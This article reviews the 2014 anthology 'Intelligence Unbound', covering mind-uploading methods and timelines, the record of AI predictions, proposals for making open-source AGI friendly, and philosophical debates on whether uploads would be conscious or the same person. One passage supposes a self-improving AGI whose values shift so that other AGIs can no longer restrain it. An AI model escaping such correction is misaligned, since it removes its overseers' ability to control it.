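# "Intelligence Unbound" (2014): the Blackford and Broderick anthology on uploaded and machine minds

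## The book and its forecasts of machine minds

*Intelligence Unbound: The Future of Uploaded and Machine Minds* is a 2014 Wiley-Blackwell anthology of 21 chapters about computers that might one day think as well as people do and people who might live on as computer programs. Its editors, Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick (2014), each wrote an introduction. Blackford is an Australian philosopher and literary critic, and Broderick had already written novels and an early popular book on runaway technological change.

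Academic philosophers are the largest group of contributors. The rest include AI developers, neuroscientists, an economist, a sociologist, a science fiction novelist, and a pediatric cardiologist from Malta who writes about *Star Trek*. Several contributors belong to the transhumanist movement, which favors using technology to overcome the biological limits of human life.

The chapters fall into groups by question, though the book has no formal parts. The first four ask how machine intelligence will develop and whether people can steer it. Two more, by Randal Koene and Naomi Wellington, cover techniques for getting a mind out of a brain. In the middle chapters, philosophers argue over whether such a mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Most of the later chapters imagine what life would be like afterwards, ending with the economist Robin Hanson's picture of an economy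 of copied workers. One pair of authors argues instead that death is better than immortality.

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, recommended the book in a post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calling it "perhaps the most detailed, sophisticated and thoughtful treatment of the topic." The institute had close ties to the book, since one contributor, James Hughes, was its executive director and Blackford edited its journal. Though he praised the book, Danaher thought no one knew whether the technology would work.

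### What uploading would involve

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer, and the resulting mind is called an upload. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain, building a model detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works, and running the model. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three procedures in his chapter, *Mind Uploading*.

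In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where its neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave. Chalmers reports that many people expect this to be the first form of uploading to become feasible.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain while it is still working. A tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns its behavior and connections, and takes its place once the imitation is good enough. The device then moves on to other neurons until a computer is doing all the processing.

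Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. The same devices might do this if they monitored the brain without replacing any of it. A better tool would be a scanner like today's functional MRI machines, but precise enough to record the activity of single neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons). Chalmers saw no prospect of such a scanner in the near future. This procedure is the hardest case in the dispute over survival, because the original person is still there when the copy wakes up.

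All three procedures depend on knowing what each part of a brain does as well as where it is. The replacement device can get this information by monitoring a live neuron, while a technician with frozen slices has to infer it from dead tissue.

### Broderick's estimate and Koene's program

In the first introduction, Broderick expects machines to reach or exceed the highest human level within 25 to 100 years. On emulation, the book cites a simulation in which Japan's K supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1 percent of a human brain.

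The simulation took forty minutes, or 2,400 seconds, to model one second of activity in a hundredth of the brain. Simulating the whole brain in real time would therefore take 240,000 times more computing power, which Broderick rounds to a quarter of a million. That is about 18 doublings, since 2 to the 18th power is roughly 262,000. At 18 months per doubling, the popular version of Moore's law, 18 doublings would take 27 years, until about 2040. Broderick's estimate is "perhaps 30 more years."

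The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the K simulation has the right level of detail. If a mind depends on chemistry inside each cell, and modeling this chemistry takes a thousand times more computing, that adds ten doublings, or 15 years. The date also depends on how fast chips improve. Broderick's footnote gives two rates, with performance doubling every 18 months and the number of transistors on a chip every two years. At the slower rate, the 18 doublings take 36 years, which moves the date to about 2049. However, the fastest machine of mid-2013, China's Tianhe-2, was already about five times as fast as K, which would shorten the wait by more than three years.

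Broderick also quotes the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann, who expected computers to represent a whole brain, down to single nerve cells and their synapses, within a decade. This forecast is compatible with the 30-year figure. Diesmann had in mind exascale computers, about a hundred times as fast as K. That speedup is enough to go from simulating 1 percent of a brain to simulating all of it, provided the computation needed grows in proportion to the size of the simulation. The simulation would still need 40 minutes for every second of brain time. Exascale machines arrived in 2022.

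Broderick's figure leaves out the scan. Even a fast enough computer can't emulate a person without data from a real brain. Koene, a neuroscientist and engineer, founded the Carboncopies foundation to promote the field of mind emulation. According to Blackford's summary of his chapter, Koene thinks emulation of human minds should be possible within a few decades and expects early breakthroughs in mapping brain activity on a large scale and at high resolution.

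Koene treats the problem as engineering, with tools that improve through repeated rounds of modeling and measurement. Researchers must settle how much detail matters, map the brain's structure, record its activity, and fit a model whose behavior they can check against the recordings. Fitting the model is the hard part. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation*, Koene complained that the best-known report on emulation, from 2007, dealt almost entirely with gathering structural data and skipped system identification, the engineering term for working out the rule by which an unknown "black box" turns its inputs into its outputs. A wiring diagram alone doesn't show what a neuron will do when another neuron connected to it fires. Koene argued that until researchers can work this out, they can't say what level of detail an emulation needs.

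Koene was confident that mind uploading would be achieved, but he denied that anyone had yet published a proper plan for achieving it, so it is hard to derive a date from his view. "A few decades" is best read as an engineer's judgment that there is no known obstacle.

Since then, researchers have made more progress in measuring brains than in emulating them. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) reports that they can now record from every neuron in a few suitable animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the larvae of zebrafish and fruit flies. They also have complete maps of the connections between neurons, called connectomes, for the worm and the fruit fly. The worm has 302 neurons and the adult fly about 140,000. A human brain has tens of billions, with more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*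 MIT researchers in that article still treat uploading as hypothetical.

The argument about detail also continues. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list ion concentrations, receptor density and chemical changes to proteins among the components of a brain's state, and they call a whole-brain simulation "plausible." The Human Brain Project, a €1.3 billion European program that Broderick cited as a step toward a complete virtual brain, ended in 2023 without producing one. A date around 2040 for the hardware may hold up, but nothing published so far supports any date for scanning and modeling a human brain.

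### Sudden leaps, and the record of AI predictions

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who had worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes about AI that people build from scratch, without starting from a brain. In Blackford's summary, Anissimov argues that such AI will bring sharp, rapid change and produce an extraordinary variety of designs, especially once powerful AI systems take part in AI research.

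The reasoning goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Broderick's introduction explains why software might be able to do this when people can't. A program might read and rewrite its own source code, its circuits could run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, and its memory wouldn't have to fit inside a skull. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, progress speeds up and a merely competent system may soon be far ahead of everyone, but progress levels off if improvements get harder to find. The forecast depends on which of these is true, and in 2014 nobody had data to settle it.

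In their chapter, "Who Knows Anything about Anything about AI?", Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone could forecast such things with confidence. The study behind the chapter appears in full in two papers co-written with Kaj Sotala. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance.

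*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years even after excluding dates beyond 2100. Over a third of the predictors expected AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, which is near enough to make the work seem urgent but too far off for them to soon be proved wrong. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which contradicts the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

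Armstrong and Sotala's most noticed finding, that 62 experts did no better than 33 non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each predictor had reached a date, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

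Armstrong then compared groups of predictors and found differences. Among researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human), 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of this last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, and most of the predicted dates had yet to arrive, so the figures can't show who was right. Grace's correction removes the evidence for the chapter's claim that experts forecast no better than anyone else. Readers of the anthology can therefore disregard that claim, though the correction doesn't show that experts forecast well.

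Most of the reasons for doubt still hold. Armstrong and colleagues note from the psychological literature that experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks. People forecasting a machine that nobody has built get neither feedback nor repetition. Their historical cases also support doubt. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, were as well qualified as anyone, but they expected significant progress on language and abstraction in a single summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the day would fade. But he also held that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, which language models now handle routinely.

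Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished between grind and insight, which bears on the whole anthology. Grind is work that can be done with enough money and effort, and managers can schedule it fairly well. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, so it can't be scheduled. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought whole brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which someone had made a convincing case that grind would be enough. They were referring to the same report that Koene criticized for neglecting system identification, and if Koene was right, the case was weaker than they supposed.

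### Steering machine minds

If the timing is so uncertain, what could developers do in advance? Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt were building OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), an earlier version of their chapter, they say that no method will guarantee that a superhuman machine treats people well. They aim only to improve the odds of "Friendliness," the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's word for AI that acts with human benefit in mind.

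Goertzel and Pitt prefer to develop advanced AI openly, partly because they distrust any self-appointed elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. Public code also gets more scrutiny, and secrecy protects less than it seems to, because a member of the project can defect or an outside power can seize it. Terrorists could copy the code, but Goertzel and Pitt reply that plenty of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups seldom have the engineers to use it. They admit they can't quantify this, and it is the weakest point in their case, because an advanced AI might supply the skill that such groups lack.

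They think government bans are unlikely to work. Once a breakthrough makes AGI look close, countries that restrict development will lose ground to countries that don't, and a hidden software project is much harder to detect than a nuclear test. Before such a breakthrough, nobody can draw a legal line between ordinary useful software and the early stages of AGI. A failed ban might put the least scrupulous developers ahead.

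Their nine measures include giving the machine the capacity for every sort of ethical understanding that people have, from empathy to abstract reasoning, and a stable hierarchy of goals, which they think is safer than copying the muddled motives of humans. People should teach it ethics in stages, somewhat as children are taught, and stay closely involved while it first learns to improve itself. They also want AGI tied closely to the internet and its users, better online tools for finding common ground between people who disagree, and a community of AGIs that can correct a member that goes astray. Finally, they advise developing ethical theory and software together, and starting early.

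The argument for starting early is that the same ideas yield slower progress on weak computers than on strong ones, so a field that begins sooner has more time to notice its mistakes. This helps only if the early work is on the kind of system that later becomes powerful. Goertzel and Pitt concede that Anissimov's scenario is a problem for the community of AGIs. If one member improves itself abruptly and its values shift in the process, the others can no longer restrain it.

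The chapter by James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, describes a much more immediate technology, "conscience apps" on ordinary phones that remind people of their goals and urge them to follow through. By Blackford's account, Hughes sees phones becoming tutors, counselors and external consciences. Blackford adds that apps are unlikely to settle the deepest moral questions. Hughes's forecast was a safe one, since such apps were already on sale.

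### The forecasts in late 2026

METR, an organization that tests AI models, now has data on Anissimov's subject. It measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. By comparison, Broderick forecast that computers would double in power every 18 months.

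Whether this vindicates Anissimov depends on what counts as a leap. A steady doubling is fast but not sudden, and it doesn't resemble a machine pulling away from all its rivals within days. But the mechanism is the loop Good described, with people still involved. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the gain.

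Armstrong and ÓhÉigeartaigh can point to forecasters who have seen the same rapid progress and still disagree. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel hosted that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

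Broderick's range of 25 to 100 years, which begins in 2039, now looks too cautious at the near end. The reason is how the introduction framed the problem. Broderick attributed the absence of intelligent machines partly to the gap in raw power between computers and the brain, then turned directly to what simulating a brain would require. But the models that METR tests are neural networks that developers trained largely on human writing, without scanning a brain. Capable AI arrived before anyone had come close to emulating a human brain.

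## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and is uploading worth the risk?

An AI model can be useful whether or not it is conscious, but consciousness matters far more to a person considering uploading. A program that had their memories and talked as they do, but experienced nothing, would be a poor way of living on. Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean that there is something it is like to see, hear, feel or think, and an upload without it would have at best a "zombified existence."

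No instrument detects consciousness, and Chalmers doubts that even a complete physical description of a brain would reveal it. He cites the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist in a black-and-white room who knows every physical fact about color vision but not what it is like to see red. If physical knowledge leaves out experience in this way, engineers could check every part of an upload and still not know whether it had experiences.

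Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires. According to functionalism, it depends on causal organization, meaning what the parts of a system do and how they affect one another, so silicon might support it as well as cells do. According to the biological view, running the right computation is not enough, because consciousness depends on physical powers that brains have. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He says that nobody can explain how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and that he knows of no difference between them that would favor neurons. This gives functionalism the benefit of the doubt, but his main argument is meant to support it more strongly.

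### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers assumes that engineers can build a functional isomorph of a brain, a system whose parts do the same things and interact in the same ways as the brain's parts, whatever they are made of. Each neuron has a computational counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and so do other cells and smaller components wherever they affect how the brain functions. Chalmers grants that this may be impossible, because neurons might do something that no computer can calculate. He assumes they don't, and asks whether the isomorph would be conscious.

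Suppose the engineers upload a person gradually. They replace one of her neurons with a device that sends its neighbors exactly the signals the neuron would have sent. The rest of her brain works as before, and she behaves as before, still saying "yes" when a friend asks whether she is conscious. The engineers replace a second neuron, then a third, until none are left. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually, or lasted throughout.

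Suppose her consciousness vanished when the engineers replaced the 50,000th neuron. They could have replaced that neuron in ten pieces. Then her consciousness would either have faded over the ten steps, which is the second possibility, or have vanished with a single piece, which they could have divided again. So either the loss is gradual or a rich mental life depends on one speck of matter, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. Danaher, in the post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that recommended the anthology, adds that people lose brain cells all the time without losing consciousness.

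Her consciousness might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, or see but no longer hear. Yet every part of her brain, old or new, would still do its job, so she would sort red apples from green ones, enjoy talking about music, and believe that nothing had changed. She would be conscious and functioning perfectly, but badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers also finds this hard to take seriously, and concludes that her consciousness most probably lasts throughout, which would mean the finished upload is conscious.

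Chalmers calls consciousness an "organizational invariant," meaning that two systems with the same causal organization have the same conscious states. The replacement argument alone shows only that the upload would be conscious in some way. To show that its experiences would match the original's, he uses the "dancing qualia" argument from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. In this thought experiment, a switch connects a person's brain either to a neural circuit or to its silicon duplicate. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch might change her experience from red to blue and back, and she would never notice.

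Both arguments depend on the idea that a normally functioning person can't be so mistaken about her own mind. Danaher suspects that this takes functionalism for granted. If beliefs about experience depend on functional organization while experience depends on biology, a person's beliefs about her experience could be wrong in just the way Chalmers rules out. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose chapter advises against uploading, described such a case in an earlier version of the chapter, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011). He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. Patients often learn what they have lost by failing at things they used to do. A person whose implants did everything for her would never fail, so she might never find out that her mind was shrinking.

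Agar's comparison shows that fading is conceivable, which Chalmers doesn't deny, but it gives no reason to think that fading would happen. Chalmers also predicts that people will accept uploads as conscious once their own friends and relatives have had partial replacements and behave normally. They probably will, but Agar's comparison shows why their acceptance would be no evidence about what the friends and relatives experience, who would behave just as normally if their consciousness had faded.

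Danaher also objects to the isomorph itself, which he calls a "pretty colossal assumption." Any model of a brain leaves things out, and nobody knows which details are safe to omit. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can observe from outside everything a heart needs to do, but they can't observe consciousness that way. This is a stronger objection to building an isomorph than to Chalmers's argument. The isomorph has to match how each part of the brain affects the others, which researchers can in principle measure from outside, even if, as Koene complained, they don't yet know how.

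### Pigliucci's objections

The chapter after Chalmers's is a reply by the philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci, *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014). Pigliucci gives four reasons to doubt that uploads would be conscious, along with a separate argument about survival based on *Star Trek*'s transporter. Danaher examines the four reasons in a second IEET post.

Pigliucci's best-known point is that simulating a process doesn't produce its results. The blog post *consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes an earlier debate with Yudkowsky in which Pigliucci observed that a computer can simulate every chemical reaction in photosynthesis without making any sugar. Chalmers agrees about cases like this, and says that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer really is a computer. A reader commenting on *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind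 uploading* (2014), a blogger's response to the chapter, made the same point with a calculator and asked whether consciousness is more like a calculation or sugar.

The photosynthesis example doesn't answer that question, and it fits the gradual case badly. If engineers replaced a plant's chloroplasts with simulations, the plant would run out of sugar and die. If they replaced a neuron with a device, the neighboring neurons would still receive real signals, and nobody could detect anything wrong. To keep the comparison, Pigliucci would have to hold that brains produce consciousness as leaves produce sugar, but that the rest of the brain works equally well without it. Blackford also notes that a computer model of a tornado clearly wrecks no houses because the damage comes from fast-moving air. Nobody has identified what the corresponding ingredient of thought would be.

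Pigliucci's second objection concerns the Church-Turing thesis, which is roughly that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can carry out any procedure that consists of mechanically following fixed rules. Citing the Turing scholar Jack Copeland, Pigliucci points out that this doesn't mean a Turing machine can calculate everything that any possible machine could. So even if the brain is a machine, it doesn't follow that a computer can do what the brain does.

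Pigliucci is right about the logic, but Chalmers never makes that inference. Chalmers says that noncomputable neurons would make a computational isomorph impossible, and Pigliucci offers no evidence that such neurons exist. Danaher replies that a mind could run on another kind of machine, perhaps an analog one, and still count as computational. That would defend the possibility of artificial minds in general, but not the usual plan of running an upload on a digital computer.

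In his third objection, Pigliucci cites Jerry Fodor, a founder of the computational theory of mind who came to think it explained only part of the mind. Fodor distinguished modular processes, which handle specialized tasks, from global ones, which he thought were not computational in any strong sense. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the global processes. Danaher dismisses this as an appeal to authority, since Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasoning and doesn't mention the reply by the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Fodor was criticizing. The objection also doesn't address Chalmers's argument, because a simulation that copies every neuron doesn't require a theory of how global thought works. If the behavior of each neuron and its connections is computable, so is the behavior of the whole brain, including its global processes.

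Pigliucci's last objection, about chemistry, is the most serious. Life on Earth is based on carbon, and he considers silicon the only other element that might form molecules complex enough for life. Neurons also need particular chemistry to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, so "not just any chemical will do" as a replacement. A device that replaced a neuron in a living brain would have to handle real neurotransmitters for as long as any neighboring neurons remained. Chalmers's version of gradual uploading partly allows for this, since it might leave a neuron's chemical receptors in place and move only the processing to a computer. But a neuron's function includes its growth and long-term chemical changes, so the device would have to reproduce their effects too.

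Danaher thinks Pigliucci's argument here is strong. If engineers copy everything, they have built another biological brain, and if they leave something out, it may be what matters for consciousness. Yet Pigliucci calls it an "exclusively empirical question" whether silicon neurons would work. Not knowing how to build an isomorph is a reason to doubt that anyone will build one soon, but it doesn't show that a conscious upload is impossible.

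According to the blogger, Pigliucci also says that separating consciousness from biology amounts to dualism, the view that the mind is something more than physical. Chalmers is a dualist of a sort. He thinks experience is a further property of the world that physics leaves out, and that a machine with the right organization could have it. But the replacement argument doesn't depend on dualism, so a functionalist who thinks everything is physical can use it too.

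Chalmers and Pigliucci are closer than their exchange suggests. Chalmers describes biological theorists as holding that no nonbiological system can be conscious, but Blackford reports that Pigliucci rejects this description. Pigliucci and the philosopher John Searle instead deny that a machine could be conscious merely by processing information as a digital computer does. Some other kind of physical system, not yet identified, might have the same powers as a brain. Pigliucci could therefore accept that consciousness survives replacement by artificial neurons that share those powers. He and Chalmers disagree about devices that share only a neuron's inputs and outputs, and that disagreement depends entirely on whether it is believable that consciousness would fade as such devices replaced neurons.

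### Searle's Wager

Agar leaves the dispute open and concludes that a sensible person should refuse to upload while it is unresolved.

The threat comes from Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle answers written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in an English rule book. People outside the room take the answers for a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also handles symbols by rule, understands nothing either. Agar calls this position weak AI, the view that computers can only simulate thought, in contrast to strong AI, the view that they might really think.

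Agar models his "Searle's Wager" on Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A person chooses whether to upload, a procedure that destroys her brain, and either strong AI or Searle is right. If she refuses, she lives on with whatever enhancements a biological brain can take. She has missed the greater enhancements of uploading if strong AI is true, and has escaped death if Searle is right. If she uploads and strong AI is true, she lives on with a vastly improved mind and no diseases. If she uploads and Searle is right, she is dead, and a machine that experiences nothing has taken her place.

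Agar supposes that someone is 80 percent confident that computers can think, and maintains that the remaining 20 percent doubt, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. He doesn't calculate this, but a simple example shows how good life as an upload would have to be to justify the risk. Let death be worth zero, let B be the value of the biological life she would give up, and let U be the value of life as a successful upload. If she refuses, she gets B whether or not computers can think. If she uploads, she gets U with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so the expected value is 0.8 × U. This is greater than B only if U is more than B ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 times B.

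A life 25 percent better is a small improvement to expect from a technology that, according to Kurzweil, would let people think thousands to millions of times faster. If she were 95 percent confident that the upload would be conscious, its life would need to be only about 5 percent better. The calculation also ignores the chance that a conscious upload would be somebody else. If she put that chance at 20 percent as well, her chance of success would fall to 64 percent, and the upload's life would need to be about 56 percent better. Uploading could still be worth the risk in all of these cases. For the wager to work, Agar has to show that the gain would be small, and he gives two arguments for this.

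One is that people value large gains less than their size suggests. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million have the same expected payoff, $100,000, but most people would prefer the first because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, Agar expects modest enhancements to give people long lives, good health, more skill at bridge and an easier time learning foreign languages, and people have few desires that only a mind the size of a galaxy could satisfy.

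Agar also thinks that if a person became a much greater mind, that mind might be worse by her present standards, because it might no longer care about the same things. Most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would stop caring about their children as to learn that they would be unable to protect them.

Agar also worries about speed. The brain does its fastest work, such as keeping a person upright, unconsciously. If consciousness can't keep up beyond a certain rate, speeding up an upload might extinguish its consciousness, while slowing the upload down would remove much of the reason for uploading. Agar acknowledges that this is speculation, but it means that someone deciding whether to upload can't weigh the benefits and the risk separately.

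The value of the life she gives up matters just as much. Someone who expects another thousand healthy years would need the equivalent of 1,250 such years from the upload, while someone with six months to live would need only the equivalent of seven and a half months. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people who are dying, and credits the point to Mark Walker, another contributor to the anthology.

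Agar answers that few candidates will be dying. He borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity," the stage at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar expects this to come before uploading, which would require a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert all of it into computation. In a review of Agar's earlier book, quoted in a discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this reliance on life extension techno-optimistic. The criticism is fair, because a skeptic about uploading needs a reason to be so much more hopeful about de Grey's program. And even if Agar has the order right, a patient whom the available treatments can't save gains nothing from other people living for centuries.

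Testing beforehand might not reduce the risk. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic with an implant, then asking her whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels any different. She might well say no even if Searle were right, because the implant could calculate without consciousness and pass the answer, 25, to the parts of her that are still conscious. Asking finished uploads wouldn't help either, since both sides expect them to insist that they are conscious.

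### Levy's objection and Agar's answer

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy criticized an earlier version of the argument from Agar's 2010 book *Humanity's End*, which said that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. Levy replied that nearly everything people do carries some chance of death, so a rule against all such actions can't guide anyone. As Danaher explains in an IEET post on the exchange, the rule would forbid crossing the road. It would also forbid the brain implants that Agar recommends as the safe alternative, because he might be wrong to assume that surgeons can replace some parts of the brain without ending consciousness. Levy also argued that uploading is probably less likely to kill people than Agar thinks.

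The objection defeats the sentence Levy attacked, but not the wager as a whole. Pascal could ignore small probabilities because heaven is an infinite reward, while Agar's stakes are finite. In his 2011 paper, Agar repeats the sentence about a nonzero chance, but a few paragraphs later he says that the probabilities do matter. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded the point outright in his reply to Levy, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012).

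Agar then argued that the risk is still too high, on grounds of epistemic modesty. When people who know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive disagree with you about a fact, he says, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He asks readers to imagine an all-knowing being who offers them a bet on their philosophical beliefs, in which they win a small sum of money if they are right and die if they are wrong. Agar is fairly sure everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it.

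Danaher objects that this is the same wager applied to more topics. The size of the prize is a bigger problem. Almost anyone would refuse to risk death for a small sum, but Agar and Levy disagree about whether uploading offers a small gain or an enormous one.

Levy has the stronger argument on that question. As Danaher explains in another IEET post, Levy objects that Agar changes his point of view partway through. Agar describes what the candidate would lose by imagining a healthy, already enhanced person of the future, but he relies on the desires of people today to describe what she would gain. Levy compares a guaranteed £1 million with a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble. Similarly, a woman who has had perfect health and fluent Mandarin for 300 years may want something more.

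Agar answers that the "something more" may not be worth having. Kurzweil imagines intelligence spreading until it fills the universe, and Agar doubts that anything recognizable as an individual would survive the process. Danaher sees some merit in this but points out that an upload needn't expand like that. But a modest upload may offer little that an enhanced body doesn't. So Agar's advice is sound for healthy people with good alternatives, but it gives a dying person no strong reason to refuse to upload.

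### Have they changed their minds?

Chalmers has kept the same general position. *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), a blog post about his later work, describes him as still open to machine consciousness, while accepting that nobody can ever know for certain whether an upload is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft book, *AI and Consciousness*, cites Chalmers's 2023 estimate of about a 25 percent chance of conscious AI within a decade.

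In 2025 Chalmers co-authored *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, which *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls seminal. The co-authored paper's method is to check AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Even if Chalmers is right about uploads, his replacement argument can't settle whether today's language models are conscious, because they aren't functional copies of anyone's brain.

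Pigliucci and Agar have no well-known work on machine consciousness from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether either has changed his position. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent new defender of the biological view, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being alive. Like Pigliucci, Seth does not rule out artificial minds. He thinks that AI is more likely to be conscious the more closely it resembles a living thing.

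## Would the upload be the same person?

Even if an upload would be conscious, it might be a different person with the original's memories, and the original might be dead. Chalmers illustrates the problem with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experience as he does, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. The two are exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, meaning they are not one and the same person.

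The argument about replacing neurons therefore can't settle this question, because the twin has the same organization as Chalmers but is somebody else.

Biological theories of identity say that a person survives only if her brain or living body does. Psychological theories require the right sort of continuity between earlier and later mental states, such as memories and intentions. Further-fact theories say that identity goes beyond all the physical and psychological facts, as it might if people had souls. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent favored a psychological view, 17 percent a biological view and 12 percent a further-fact view.

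The survey also asked about the teletransporter, a machine that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. It destroys a traveler's body on Earth while recording the state of every cell, and a second machine on Mars uses the record to build an exact copy from new matter. Of the philosophers surveyed, 38 percent said the traveler survives and 31 percent said she dies. Among supporters of a psychological view, 67 percent chose survival and 22 percent chose death, compared with 12 percent and 70 percent among supporters of a biological view.

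The organizers repeated the survey in 2020 with a wider group and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of those who answered, 54 percent said death and 27.5 percent said survival. The question didn't separate doubts about identity from doubts about consciousness, and 67 percent of those asked about Searle's Chinese Room said it doesn't understand Chinese. The question also didn't specify whether the replacement was sudden or gradual, which matters a great deal to Chalmers.

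### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers presents one argument that destructive uploading is death and another that it is survival. In the first, technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. BioDave still has the original brain, and DigiDave runs on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's possessions and friends. The argument then runs:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
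2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

An optimist could reject the second premise by adopting a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. For Dave, that is BioDave if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to somebody else's body. Dave wakes up in the computer if the technicians kill BioDave, and otherwise in his old body.

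Rejecting the first premise is harder. If DigiDave is Dave, then so is BioDave, who has at least as good a claim. BioDave and DigiDave would then be the same person, even though they may already be thinking and feeling different things.

A third reply treats uploading as fission, like a case in which surgeons put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies and both halves go on working. Parfit held that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but has the relation to both that matters in survival. This reply accepts that DigiDave isn't identical to Dave but denies that this is as bad as death. But if Dave has that relation to DigiDave as well as to BioDave, it is unclear why BioDave alone should keep the house.

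In the second argument, engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months no biological brain is left. Chalmers calls the final result Dave100:

1. In every month, the person at the end is identical to the person at the beginning.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave100 is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave100 is identical to Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that a single month's work killed Dave. If we divide that month's work into ever smaller steps, as in the argument about consciousness, the fatal step would be the replacement of a single neuron. The ordinary death of brain cells might then be killing people without their knowing it.

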